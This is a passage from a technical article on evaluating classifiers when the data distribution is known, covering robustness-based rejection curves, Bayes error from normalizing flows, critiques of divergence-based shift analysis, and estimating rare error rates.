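To compare the measures, Detavernier and De Bock drew the accuracy-acceptance curves described earlier, which plot top-N accuracy against the share accepted. A better ranking gives a higher curve.

The curves for the uncertainty measures fell as training sets became smaller. They also fell behind the robustness curves as γ increased, especially with small training sets. The robustness curves stayed relatively high and dropped considerably only in the hardest setting, with 25 training cases and γ = 0.4. With 100 cases and no shift, robustness was competitive with uncertainty, so the researchers saw no loss of performance from the added protection. Local robustness did slightly better on small training sets without shift, and global robustness did better when small training sets and shift were combined. Robustness results also varied less from one training set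 to another.

### The curve as a sum

The specified probabilities give the whole accuracy-acceptance curve without a test set. The evaluator needs four values for each of the 72 inputs:

1. the label the classifier predicts;
2. the value of the reliability measure;
3. the probability of the input, Q(x);
4. the probability of the input together with the predicted label.

Summing the fourth value over all inputs gives the exact accuracy. For the curve, the evaluator sorts the inputs by the measure and keeps running totals of the third value, Q(x), and the fourth. The total of Q(x) is the share accepted, and dividing the fourth value's total by it gives the accuracy of accepted predictions.

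In the example with classes A, B and C, summing over the 72 inputs gives an accuracy of 96.2% on the structured part. On the uniformly random part, any classifier is right a third of the time. The exact accuracy under Q is therefore 0.7 × 96.2% + 0.3 × 33.3% = 77.3%. The same sums give the accuracy of accepted predictions under two of the rankings.

| Share accepted | Ranked by global robustness | Ranked by the classifier's own probability |
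|---|---|---|
| 38% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 53% | 94.3% | 94.0% |
| 66% | 90.9% | 89.9% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 86.1% |
| 100% | 77.3% | 77.3% |

The first row contains only the three inputs whose values are all typical of one class, and both measures rank them at the top. Global robustness is ahead by at most about one percentage point. The gap could be larger for the classifiers in the experiment, which were trained on as few as 25 cases.

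Summation would also have taken fewer predictions. Evaluating 900 classifiers on 72 inputs takes 64,800 predictions, while evaluating each classifier on 1,000 test cases takes 900,000. Training sets still need to be sampled, because there are more than 10³³ possible sets of 25 cases, even ignoring their order.

### What the test set adds

An accuracy of 70% measured on 1,000 test cases has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If the system accepts only 100 cases and gets 90% of them right, the standard error is 3 points. The left end of each curve, which covers the predictions a cautious user would accept first, is therefore the noisiest part.

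Averaging over 100 classifiers removes little of this error because they all face the same 1,000 cases. If the sample happens to include too many easy inputs, the measured accuracy of almost every classifier is too high. If the test-set errors of any two classifiers have a correlation of 0.8, averaging over 100 classifiers lowers the standard error only from 1.4 to 1.3 points, whereas using a separate test set for each classifier would lower it to 0.14. The standard deviation across the 100 classifiers measures how much results vary between training sets. It does not reveal an error common to all the classifiers, because such an error shifts the average without increasing the spread.

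Sampling error affects comparisons between measures less. When the two rankings in the table each accept 66% of cases, they mostly accept the same ones. In a test set of 1,000, each would accept about 64 cases that the other rejects, and only these affect the difference. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 if each ranking had its own test set. Even so, the true difference in this example is only 1.1 points, so a comparison on one shared test set could easily miss it. The larger gaps between the published curves are more reliable than the exact height of any one curve.

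Test cases with identical features also complicate the sampled curve. In the example, the input with all values typical of A has a probability of 15% under Q, so about 150 of the 1,000 test cases are copies of it. The copies all have the same robustness value, so their order is arbitrary. If this input ranks first, the first 15% of a sampled curve depends on that order, whereas the exact curve is flat there, at 98.1%.

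### How far a random shift generalizes

An exact sum would settle how the measures compare on this Q. Whether the result applies to other shifts depends on how P and Q differ.

The total variation distance between P and Q is γ times the distance between S and Q, so it is at most γ. No classifier's accuracy can differ between P and Q by more than the total variation distance between them. If the random numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, S and Q are about 0.58 apart, so P and Q are about 0.12 apart for γ = 0.2 and 0.23 apart for γ = 0.4.

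The shift to Q also makes the classifier's task easier, because 70% of Q is structured, compared with only 42% of the training distribution at γ = 0.4. With the random parts spread evenly, a classifier that has learned the structure is about 60% accurate on the training distribution and 77% accurate on Q. The experiment therefore tests whether a ranking survives noisy training data. It does not test what happens when a classifier is trained on clean data and used on noisy data.

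The shift is spread out in a way that suits global robustness. At γ = 0.4, S contributes an average of only 0.19 percentage points to the probability of each pair. This is too little to change the best label at a common input but can be enough at a rare one, where global robustness is low. The shift also has the same mathematical form as the disturbance on which the measure is based, since both mix one distribution with another.

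A concentrated shift of similar size could do far more damage. Suppose that after training, cases with all values typical of A belong to class B more often, moving 10 percentage points of probability from label A to label B. The total variation distance is 0.10, less than the approximate value for γ = 0.2. Accuracy on this input falls from 98% to 32%, yet the input remains at or near the top of both rankings. Neither measure can detect the change because each depends only on what the classifier has learned.

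A prediction is guaranteed to stay the same under any disturbance smaller than its robustness value, but this guarantee is too weak to explain these results. Q counts as a disturbance of P of size ε only if Q(x, y) is at least (1 − ε)P(x, y) for every pair. At γ = 0.2 with evenly spread random parts, this requires an ε of about 0.32, and uneven random parts require a larger one. The highest robustness value in the example is only 0.17. Global robustness is therefore useful here for ranking predictions, but it doesn't prove that a particular prediction will stay the same under the shift. Detavernier and De Bock wanted to understand better why and when the approach works, and to test it on real data.

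### Without shift, no consistent winner on real data

In *Robustness and uncertainty* (December 2025), Detavernier and De Bock reported results on 14 real datasets, on subjects such as credit applications, solar flares and student grades. They removed continuous features, trained a naive Bayes classifier on about 60% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, without introducing any shift. They summarized each accuracy-rejection curve (an accuracy-acceptance curve plotted against the share rejected) by its average height. Entropy had the best average on eight datasets, local robustness on five and global robustness on one. They concluded that none of the three was clearly best.

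They also combined two measures by taking a weighted average of each case's positions in the two rankings. On a breast cancer dataset, combining entropy with global robustness raised the average height of the curve only from 0.9968 to 0.9978, but with 10% of cases rejected, it raised accuracy by more than a percentage point and cut the share of errors by more than half. The gain barely shows in the average because the curves are identical at high rejection rates.

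In March 2026, Detavernier and De Bock reused the same datasets with more uncertainty measures and a second type of classifier, the generative forest. A generative forest is a version of the random forest that learns a full joint distribution. Without shift, local robustness had the highest average on 6 of 14 datasets for naive Bayes and 7 of 14 for generative forests. For naive Bayes, the best uncertainty measures each had the highest average on three datasets.

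Such counts can change easily. With naive Bayes and no shift, whether entropy or local robustness did better changed on four of the 14 datasets between the December and March papers. On the heart disease data, the average for entropy rose from 0.760 to 0.871. New random splits probably explain much of this, since the heart disease test set has only about 119 cases (40% of 297 records), although differences in data preparation may also contribute. For real data, there is no exact sum to show which result is closer to the truth.

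### Corrupted training data

The March paper also introduced a shift by giving each feature value in the training data a 0, 10% or 20% chance of being replaced by a different value chosen at random. The researchers limited training sets to 50, 100 or 200 cases and averaged the results over seven random samples of training and test data. With 50 training cases and 20% corruption, local robustness won on 9 of the 14 datasets for naive Bayes, compared with 6 in the standard setting.

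Averaged over the datasets, local robustness was also ahead of total uncertainty with small, corrupted training sets, by 0.8 percentage points, after being 1.0 point behind in the standard setting. This supports the synthetic result, although the change is modest and combines the effects of corruption and smaller training sets. Plots for one dataset, on student performance in Portuguese, show the two effects separately, and there more corruption widened the gap more than smaller training sets did. That dataset has 29 features, so at 20% corruption almost every training record has at least one wrong value and the average record has about six.

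As in the synthetic experiment, the training data are noisier than the test data. Neither experiment tests a classifier trained on clean records and then given corrupted ones.

Global robustness lost the advantage it had shown in the synthetic experiment. It won on only one of the 14 datasets under corruption and on none in the standard setting. On heart scan data with 22 features, its curve had an average height of 0.574 in the standard setting, while the best uncertainty measure reached 0.951. The 0.574 is worse than a random ranking would achieve. A classifier with accuracy a can reach an average of at most a(1 − ln a), even with a perfect ranking, so the 0.951 implies an accuracy of at least 70%, and a random ranking would have averaged at least 0.70.

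This is probably because global robustness depends so heavily on how common the input is. With four features, this helps identify inputs the classifier knows little about, but with 22, the probabilities of different inputs can vary by many orders of magnitude and outweigh the difference between the classes. How common an input is can still add information to a measure that doesn't account for it. For naive Bayes, combining global robustness with aleatoric uncertainty beat either measure alone on 8 of the 14 datasets, while combining local robustness with aleatoric uncertainty did so on only 4.

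### Continuous features and other disturbances

Global robustness fails with continuous features because any exact input has probability zero. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) avoids this by using a disturbance that limits how much the relative odds of any two events can change. Robustness is then (p₁ − p₂)/p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest posterior probabilities among the labels. This measure applies to any classifier that outputs class probabilities, and it no longer depends on how common the input is.

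With two classes, p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the measure equals 2 − 1/p₁, which increases with p₁. It therefore ranks predictions as the classifier's probability does, and can improve on that ranking only when there are three or more classes. Lassance and De Bock warn that the measure may favour overconfident predictions, and recommend calibrating the classifier first so that its probabilities match how often it is right. On 15 datasets, most with mainly continuous features, they found that the measure ranked predictions better than local robustness for generative forests.

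*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, published in September 2026, gives contrary evidence from discrete data. It covers 11 datasets without shift, ten of which have two classes. For generative forests, accuracy averaged 83.8% on the 90% of cases with the highest predicted probability, but only 81.4% on the top 10%. When the paper instead ranked predictions by local robustness, accuracy rose from about 84% to between 90.2% and 90.5%, depending on the type of disturbance.

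Two of the three disturbances were new. One allows any change to the local probabilities within a given total variation distance, and the other uses chi-squared divergence, which penalizes changes to small probabilities more heavily. For naive Bayes, the chi-squared version had the highest average curve score, 0.884, but total uncertainty was close behind at 0.882. For forests, the total variation version averaged 0.880 and the best uncertainty measure 0.877. At 90% rejection, however, forests were more accurate when epistemic uncertainty was used to reject cases (91.7%) than with any robustness measure.

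Detavernier and De Bock declined to name a best measure, partly because some differences were so small. They capped test sets at 500 cases, so at 90% rejection each run had at most 50 predictions left to score. An accuracy of 92% measured on 50 predictions has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. Averaging over ten runs and 11 datasets reduces this error, but a difference of a point or so is still hard to interpret. Robustness has the practical advantage of needing only one trained classifier, while the ensemble measures require retraining on bootstrap samples. The researchers left tests of the new versions under distribution shift to future work.

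## Image classifiers in a world defined by a generative model

The naive Bayes problem had only 72 inputs, so a short sum gave the exact accuracy. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels, far too many to list, and no simple formula describes how photographs are distributed. Some researchers therefore train a generative model on real photographs and treat the model's distribution as the training distribution, P. They can then compare a classifier with the best possible one.

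### How a normalizing flow assigns a density

In a normalizing flow, a neural network computes an invertible function between images and lists of random numbers. The list, z, has as many entries as the image, x, has pixel values, and it follows a Gaussian distribution. In one direction, the network turns a random z into a new image. In the other, it turns an image into the only z that could have produced it. The density of the image is the Gaussian density of z, multiplied by a factor for how much the function stretches or compresses space around x:

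p(x) = q(z)·|det J(x)|, with z = f(x),

where q is the Gaussian density, f is the function from images to lists, and J(x) is the matrix of its derivatives. Training adjusts the network to give real images a high density.

Suppose an image has a single pixel, x = eᶻ, where z is normally distributed with mean +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. At x = 2, z is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the stretching factor is 1/2. The density at x = 2 is then 0.190 in the positive class and 0.048 in the negative class. If the classes are equally common, the posterior probability of the positive class is 0.190/(0.190 + 0.048), or 80%, by Bayes' rule.

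The same rule applies to real images. The posterior probability of a class given an image is the frequency of the class times the density of the image under that class, divided by the sum of these products over all classes.

### Calculating the Bayes error

In the one-pixel example, the factor of 1/2 appears in both densities and cancels, so x and z give the same posterior. The best classifiers for x and z therefore make the same errors, and the Bayes error is 15.9% for both. Theisen and colleagues proved that this holds for any invertible function and any number of classes. They used a single flow for all classes and gave each class its own Gaussian mean but the same covariance. The Bayes error of the generated images then equals that of the Gaussian classes.

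With two equally common classes, the Φ formula gives this error. With more classes, the region where one class is the most probable has a flat boundary with each of the others, and calculating the error requires the Gaussian probability of that region. Theisen and colleagues estimated it with Holmes–Diaconis–Ross integration, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones over nested regions and estimates each from random draws. The result has some numerical error but no error from sampling a test set. In a two-class problem with 784 dimensions, the results closely matched the formula. Because the method uses a lot of memory, they limited their images to 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels.

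The same flow can also produce easier or harder problems. Multiplying the Gaussian covariance by the square of a temperature τ changes how spread out each class is without moving its mean. In the one-pixel example, the Bayes error is 1 − Φ(1/τ), which is 2.3% at τ = 0.5, 15.9% at τ = 1 and 30.9% at τ = 2. For synthetic versions of MNIST, the handwritten digit dataset, the Bayes error rises from 0.01% at τ = 1 to 0.7% at τ = 1.4 and 29% at τ = 3.

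Theisen and colleagues trained classifiers on 60,000 generated images at each temperature. On the digits, a small convolutional network came close to the optimum when τ was below 1. On synthetic Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), they used a Wide-ResNet, which was nearly the best classifier available for real Fashion-MNIST. It came close to the optimum only when τ was below 0.5, and the gap widened on harder versions. At τ = 1, where the Bayes error is 3.36%, they also tried a linear classifier, a network with one hidden layer and AlexNet, an older image network. Newer designs made fewer errors, but even the Wide-ResNet remained well short of the optimum.

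A test set alone would have ranked the four designs without showing how far they were from the Bayes error, the lowest error possible for someone who knows the distribution. Better designs may not be able to close the whole gap, because 60,000 images may not be enough to learn the distribution that well.

### Real classifiers that beat the calculated optimum

Theisen and colleagues also compared the Bayes errors of their flows with the lowest published errors on the corresponding real datasets. The table shows six of the 11.

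| Dataset | Bayes error of the flow | Lowest published error on real images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.80% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST by class (letters and digits) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

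On six of the 11 datasets, the published error is lower than the flow's Bayes error, which would be impossible in the long run if the flow matched the real distribution. Some of these differences could be chance. The Fashion-MNIST difference, for example, is only about 1.5 standard errors on 10,000 test images. But on CIFAR-10, a Bayes error of 2.46% implies at least 246 expected errors on that many images, and the best classifier made about 30, so the CIFAR-10 flow must generate images that are more ambiguous than real photographs.

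Theisen and colleagues suspect that the flows for photographs had too few training images. The six datasets with the best-fitting flows, all of them handwriting, fell in the same order of difficulty whether ranked by Bayes error or by published error. The calculation is therefore better for comparing the difficulty of datasets than for setting a limit on real accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that they have no clear way to tell how close a flow's Bayes error is to the true one.

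Difficulty also varies widely within a dataset. In tests of telling each CIFAR-100 class from all the others, the error for squirrels was almost five times that for wardrobes. These errors had to be estimated by sampling, because the other classes together form a mixture of 99 Gaussians and the integration method requires a single Gaussian for each class.

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, by Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, estimates the Bayes error for two-class problems without a generative model. It does this by averaging labels that express how uncertain each image's class is. If an image has a 70% chance of belonging to one class, for instance, even the best classifier has a 30% chance of being wrong on it. The estimate depends on the accuracy of these labels, not on how well a flow imitates photographs. The results suggest that recent networks may have reached,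 or nearly reached, the Bayes error on standard benchmarks.

### Animal faces with known posteriors

Khorasani and colleagues applied the idea to larger images. They trained TarFlow, a recent type of normalizing flow, on two collections. AFHQ has about 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, which they used at 256 × 256 pixels. ImageNet-64 has 1,000 classes of object at 64 × 64 pixels. Each class has its own invertible function, so the stretching factors no longer cancel and the classes share no Gaussian space in which to calculate the Bayes error. Bayes' rule still gives a posterior for each image, but they have to estimate the Bayes error by averaging over generated images.

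The best possible accuracy was 99.77% on synthetic AFHQ and about 96% on synthetic ImageNet-64. Khorasani and colleagues trained five types of network on 50,000 synthetic AFHQ images of animal faces. The networks' accuracies ranged from 97.0% (ViT-Base, a vision transformer) to 98.0% (ConvNeXt, a convolutional network). The researchers describe this as within 2–3% of the optimum, but the networks made 9 to 13 times as many errors as the best possible classifier.

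A known posterior also splits a classifier's loss into a part that more training could remove and a part that it couldn't. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. At each input,

cross-entropy = entropy of the true posterior + KL divergence from the true posterior to the classifier's probabilities.

The entropy is the aleatoric part of the loss, and the KL divergence is the epistemic error, which is zero for a perfect classifier. At x = 1 in the four-cell problem, label 1 has a true probability of 0.9. If a classifier gives it 0.7, the expected loss is 0.441 nats, made up of 0.325 nats of entropy and 0.116 nats of epistemic error. A test set would give only the total loss. The ensemble measures in the naive Bayes experiments can only estimate this split.

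On synthetic AFHQ, the average entropy, which is the irreducible part of the loss, was 0.012 nats. As the number of training images rose from 100 to 40,000, the epistemic error of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, fell from 0.160 to 0.026 nats, while that of a vision transformer fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. With 40,000 images, the epistemic error was still about twice the irreducible part for ResNet-18 and nearly ten times it for the transformer. These figures don't fit Khorasani and colleagues' explanation of why epistemic error keeps shrinking after the total loss seems to level off. They attribute this to the irreducible part dominating the total.

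The contrast between architectures also depends on which convolutional network is compared with the transformer. Power laws fitted to each network's epistemic error have an exponent of 0.039 for ResNet-50 and 0.032 for the transformer. At those rates, 100 times as much data would reduce the error by only 16% and 14%. The figures for ResNet-18 imply an exponent of about 0.3.

### A posterior with a temperature of 500

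According to the appendix, Khorasani and colleagues used a "smoothing temperature" of 500 for the AFHQ posteriors and 1 for ImageNet. Smoothing presumably divides the AFHQ log-densities by 500 before applying Bayes' rule. This temperature differs from the one that Theisen and colleagues varied, which changes the images themselves.

An AFHQ image has 196,608 pixel values, so its log-densities under two classes can easily differ by thousands of nats. If the difference is 1,500 nats and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives odds of e¹⁵⁰⁰ to 1, which is practically certainty. Smoothing reduces these odds to e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1. The most probable label stays the same, but the smoothed probabilities are no longer the posterior of the distribution that generated the images.

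If the average entropy of 0.012 nats comes from smoothed posteriors, it depends on the choice of 500 as well as on how much the classes overlap. Another published figure suggests that the entropy is smaller. Khorasani and colleagues report that an image carries 1.577 bits of information about its label, out of a maximum of 1.585 for three classes, which leaves less than 0.006 nats of uncertainty.

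Smoothing could also affect the finding that training on full posteriors works better than training on single labels. The posteriors gave higher accuracy at four of five training sizes, by up to about one percentage point. At a temperature of 1, most AFHQ posteriors would probably be so close to 0 or 1 that the two kinds of label would hardly differ.

### How closely the images resemble photographs

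Khorasani and colleagues checked in several ways whether their synthetic images resemble the real photographs.

One check was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses a pretrained network to extract features from real and generated images, then compares the features' averages and how they vary together. Lower is better, and the flows scored 28.4 on AFHQ and 13.5 on ImageNet-64. The main text says these scores are higher than those of diffusion models, another kind of image generator, because flows trade some sharpness for exact densities. The appendix instead calls the scores comparable to the state of the art.

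Another check was coverage, the share of real photographs with a generated image nearby. The researchers defined "nearby" as within the 90th percentile of the distances from real to generated images, so coverage would be about 90% however poor the flow was. The results, 90% on AFHQ and 89.9% on ImageNet-64, are therefore not evidence that the flows capture most of the variety in the photographs, though the researchers take them as a sign of it.

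The more informative texture check showed that the generated animal faces are too smooth, with pixel-level texture varying only 56–69% as much as in the photographs. Khorasani and colleagues consider this acceptable because classifiers rely mainly on shapes and parts, and because the smoothing affects every architecture they compare. The smoothness could matter more in a test of robustness to noise, because noise changes this fine detail.

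The researchers also looked for copies of training images. On AFHQ, 36% of generated images were within a distance of 10 from a training image in feature space, and the median distance was only 11. They inspected the close pairs and found similar poses and lighting but different animals. A more direct test of usefulness would be to train classifiers on generated images and measure their accuracy on real photographs.

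The flow's densities are correct by definition in the synthetic world, but they can be badly wrong for real data. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) includes an example, with known densities, of estimating the strength of a signal against a background. Separately trained flows for signal and background gave a best estimate near 3, although the true value was 1. Bayes' rule also compares separately learned densities, so a flow-based posterior for a real photograph could be wrong in the same way.

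### The shift experiment

In the shift experiment mentioned earlier, Khorasani and colleagues either made the class frequencies of synthetic AFHQ unequal, up to a 70/20/10 split, or added Gaussian noise to the pixel values, which ranged from −1 to 1. The noise had a standard deviation σ of up to 0.15.

As in the naive Bayes experiments, they applied the shifts only to the training data. For each setting, they trained a ResNet-50 on 5,000 shifted images and tested it on the same 2,000 unshifted images, repeating this with three random seeds. The validation images are a held-out fifth of the shifted training data. The table shows five of the ten settings.

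| Training data | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, no noise | 97.7% ± 0.1 | 98.2% |
| Classes 70/20/10, no noise | 97.4% ± 0.2 | 98.8% |
| Equal classes, σ = 0.05 | 97.6% ± 0.1 | 98.1% |
| Equal classes, σ = 0.10 | 95.7% ± 0.9 | 98.0% |
| Equal classes, σ = 0.15 | 76.9% ± 13.0 | 98.0% |

Khorasani and colleagues attribute the drop at σ = 0.15 to noise destroying the features that classifiers depend on. The validation accuracy contradicts this. If the validation images had the same noise, as the description implies, the classifiers recognized noisy animals 98% of the time, but after training on noisy images they failed to recognize clean ones. A classifier trained on clean images and used on noisy ones might lose more or less accuracy.

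The size of the drop is also uncertain. The ± values are standard deviations across the three seeds, so the average of 76.9% has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The 2,000-image test set adds less than one point. More training runs would therefore have reduced the uncertainty, while exact evaluation of each trained classifier would have done little to reduce it.

### Why changed class frequencies did little harm

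Under label shift, a fixed classifier's recall on each class stays the same and only the class weights change, so its accuracy can never fall below the lowest recall or rise above the highest. If three equally common classes have an average recall of 97.7%, the lowest recall is at least 93%, because the other two can't exceed 100%. Changing the frequencies to 70/20/10 could then lower accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points, and no set of frequencies could take it below 93%.

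This limit doesn't apply directly to the experiment, because Khorasani and colleagues retrained the classifier on each set of frequencies, which can change the recalls. Retraining had little effect here because the animal classes hardly overlap. A class seven times as common as another gains ln 7, or about 1.9 nats, in log-odds, which changes the predicted label only for images already close to the boundary.

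When classes overlap, retraining on uneven classes can do much more harm. In the one-feature Gaussian problem, a classifier trained on 10% positives uses a threshold of 1.10. On a test set with equal classes, it correctly classifies 46.1% of positives and 98.2% of negatives, for an accuracy of 72.1%, 12 points below the optimum. The KL divergence between the training and test class frequencies is 0.37 nats, not much more than the 0.293 nats of the 70/20/10 setting. The result on animal faces therefore doesn't show that uneven training classes are harmless in general.

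Average accuracy could also hide a larger loss in one class. The loss of 0.28 points in the 70/20/10 setting is about six of the 2,000 test images. If all six belonged to the class rarest in training, its miss rate would have risen by almost one percentage point.

### The divergence of noisy images

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters far more than its size. They repeat this in the abstract of *What Lies Beneath the Curve?*, a version of the paper listed by the ICLR machine-learning conference. The conclusion rests on the main text's claim that noise with σ = 0.15 and the uneven classes have comparable KL divergences. They also fitted a line to the accuracy losses and found that KL divergence explained only 4% of the variation (R² = 0.042).

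The appendix contradicts the claim that the divergences were comparable. It defines the reported divergence as

KL = Σ π′(y)·ln(π′(y)/π(y)), summed over the classes y,

where π and π′ are the class frequencies before and after the shift. For uneven classes, this is the exact divergence between the two joint distributions, because the images within each class don't change. It doesn't require a flow, since the class frequencies are enough. For noise with equal classes, it is close to zero whatever the value of σ, and the appendix lists 0.0001 nats for all three noise levels.

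The R² value seems to come from this measure too, since recalculating the fit from the published means and standard deviations, with the class-frequency divergence for all 30 training runs, also gives 0.042. The fitted line slopes the wrong way, with smaller losses at larger divergences, because the most harmful setting has a recorded divergence of almost zero. The 4% therefore shows only that class frequencies don't predict the damage done by noise.

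The true divergence of the noisy images is much harder to obtain. The density of a noisy image is an integral over every clean image that could have produced it, and a flow provides no formula for that integral. The researchers also clipped noisy pixels to the range from −1 to 1, so many pixels equal exactly −1 or 1. A continuous density gives these exact values zero probability, so the divergence is technically infinite.

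If the noise is not clipped, the flow can at least provide an upper bound on the KL divergence. Independent noise never lowers entropy, so the divergence is at most the flow's average log-density on clean images minus its average log-density on noisy ones. Both averages are easy to estimate from generated images.

In a rough calculation that treats the 196,608 pixel values as independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.5, noise with σ = 0.15 has a divergence of about 376 nats, more than a thousand times that of the uneven classes. Correlated Gaussian pixels with the same average variance would give an even larger divergence. Noise would need a σ of only about 0.025 to match the divergence of the 70/20/10 setting. The classifiers lost less than 0.1 points at σ = 0.05, twice that σ, so the experiment provides no evidence that noise does more harm than uneven classes at equal divergence.

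Some other generative models make the effect of noise easier to calculate. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) generates handwritten digits from a mixture of factor analysers, a Gaussian mixture with a compact description of each covariance, so the best classifier can be computed. Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to a Gaussian mixture gives another Gaussian mixture, in which every variance is larger by σ². The densities of clean and noisy images are then both known, so researchers could calculate exact posteriors for noisy images and estimate the divergence between the two distributions by averaging log-density ratios over samples.

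### Why divergence is a poor guide to accuracy loss

Even a correct divergence gives little information about accuracy, because it doesn't depend on which outcomes the classifier gets wrong. In the four-cell problem, moving 10 percentage points of probability from a correct outcome to a wrong one lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%. Moving 10 points from a wrong outcome to a correct one raises it to 90%, and moving them between the two correct outcomes leaves it at 80%. The total variation distance is 0.10 in all three cases.

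KL divergence limits how much a shift can change a fixed classifier's accuracy. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) applies to shifted data, implies that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2) when KL is in nats. For 0.293 nats, accuracy can change by at most 38 points. The argument from recalls limited the loss of accuracy under the same shift to 2.6 points, which is tighter because that argument uses the kind of shift and the classifier's existing performance. Above 2 nats, Pinsker's limit exceeds 100 points and is uninformative.

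Real data show a similar pattern. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists three tabular prediction tasks whose inputs had all shifted by the same amount, with an average Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Their label frequencies had also shifted by similar amounts, yet their accuracy changed by −8.7, +13.1 and +63.4 points. The table labels these values as drops but defines them as test accuracy minus validation accuracy, so it is unclear which tasks got worse. Either way, the sizes of the input and label shifts don't explain such different results.

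In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) designed an alarm to detect harmful distribution shifts in prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are pretrained on millions of synthetic tables and can make predictions for a new table without retraining. The alarm briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions on a new batch of cases while staying accurate on a labelled reference set. If the network can do both unusually easily, the batch is probably unlike the training data. Across 14 datasets, the alarm's signal grew with the harm a shift caused rather than with the shift's size. However, their proof covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten benchmarks they checked met its condition.

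### Divergence as a warning in leukaemia samples

A divergence can still identify unreliable predictions when the shift it measures also causes errors. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues, 2026) tests this on bone marrow samples from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Flow cytometry measures the light that thousands of individual cells scatter and emit. The classifier predicts whether a patient's leukaemia has an NPM1 gene mutation, which affects early treatment but can take weeks to confirm by molecular testing.

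The researchers trained the classifier on 172 patients from 2019–2020 and tested it on two other groups from the same study. One had 156 patients from 2013–2018, whose samples were processed with the same laboratory protocol as the training samples. The other had 242 patients, whose samples were processed with a different protocol and different fluorescent dyes. In each group, 29–31% of patients had the mutation, so label shift is unlikely to explain differences in accuracy.

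Legrand and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to 1,000 cells from each patient and compared it with a mixture fitted to the training data. They measured the difference with the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. This has no exact formula for mixtures, so they estimated it from 256 random draws from each mixture. They used a labelled fifth of the test patients to choose a cut-off, withheld predictions for patients whose divergence exceeded it, and averaged the results for the rest over 20 runs.

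The method withheld 31% of predictions. Of these, 33% were wrong, compared with 13% of the predictions it kept. Almost all the benefit came from the group with different dyes, where the method kept about 60% of correct predictions but only about 20% of wrong ones. The classifier was 79% accurate in that group, so about 35% of the withheld predictions were wrong, compared with about 8% of those kept.

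In the older samples, which used the original protocol, the classifier was 84% accurate, but its errors were no further from the training data than its correct predictions. The method kept more than 95% of both. By these figures, about 70% of the wrong predictions it kept came from the older samples, the smaller of the two groups. Legrand and colleagues therefore recommend combining divergence with quality checks and the classifier's own confidence.

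## Errors too rare for a test set to find

The leukaemia classifier made mistakes often enough to be detected in a test on a few hundred patients. A classifier that fails once in 30,000 cases will usually make no errors on a test of 1,000, and it may still make none on a test of that size after a shift has made its failures far more common.

### A perfect score before and after a shift

Suppose a classifier's score is Gaussian in each class, and each class's mean lies four standard deviations from the decision boundary, on the correct side. By the recall formula for Gaussian data, the error rate is 1 − Φ(4), or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If a shift moves both means one standard deviation towards the boundary, the error rate rises to 1 − Φ(3), or 1.35 × 10⁻³, which is about 43 times higher.

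The chance that a classifier makes no errors on n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is its error rate. For 1,000 cases, this is 97% before the shift and 26% after it. An evaluator who runs one such test before the shift and one after it gets two perfect scores about a quarter of the time. Testing 10,000 shifted cases would almost certainly reveal errors, since the classifier would get about 13 of them wrong. But measuring the 43-fold rise also requires estimating the error rate before the shift, when it takes about 3 million cases to produce 100 errors.

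A perfect score limits how high the error rate can be. If the error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. So if n cases contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

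If a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 cases, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.3%. That is almost 100 times the true rate before the shift and about twice the rate after it, so a perfect score is consistent with both. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without an error, and a single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases. For the miss rate on a dangerous class, n includes only the cases in that class, so the limit is still 3% after 100 cases without a miss.

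The limit applies only to the distribution the test cases came from. In the Gaussian example, 10,000 cases from the training distribution have a 73% chance of containing no errors. When they contain none, the limit is 0.03%, but the error rate after the shift is 4.5 times that limit.

### Drawing more cases near the boundary

An evaluator may know the input density but have no formula for the error rate, as with most nonlinear classifiers. The Gaussian example shows how much knowing the density helps in estimating the error rate, because the true rate is available for comparison.

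With 1,000 ordinary draws and a true error rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the estimated error rate has a relative standard error of about 560%. The estimate is zero 97% of the time and otherwise at least 30 times the true rate.

Importance sampling instead draws inputs from another density, g, that produces errors more often, then corrects for this by weighting each draw by the density ratio:

error rate = average over draws from g of p(x)/g(x) if the classifier is wrong at x, and 0 if it is right,

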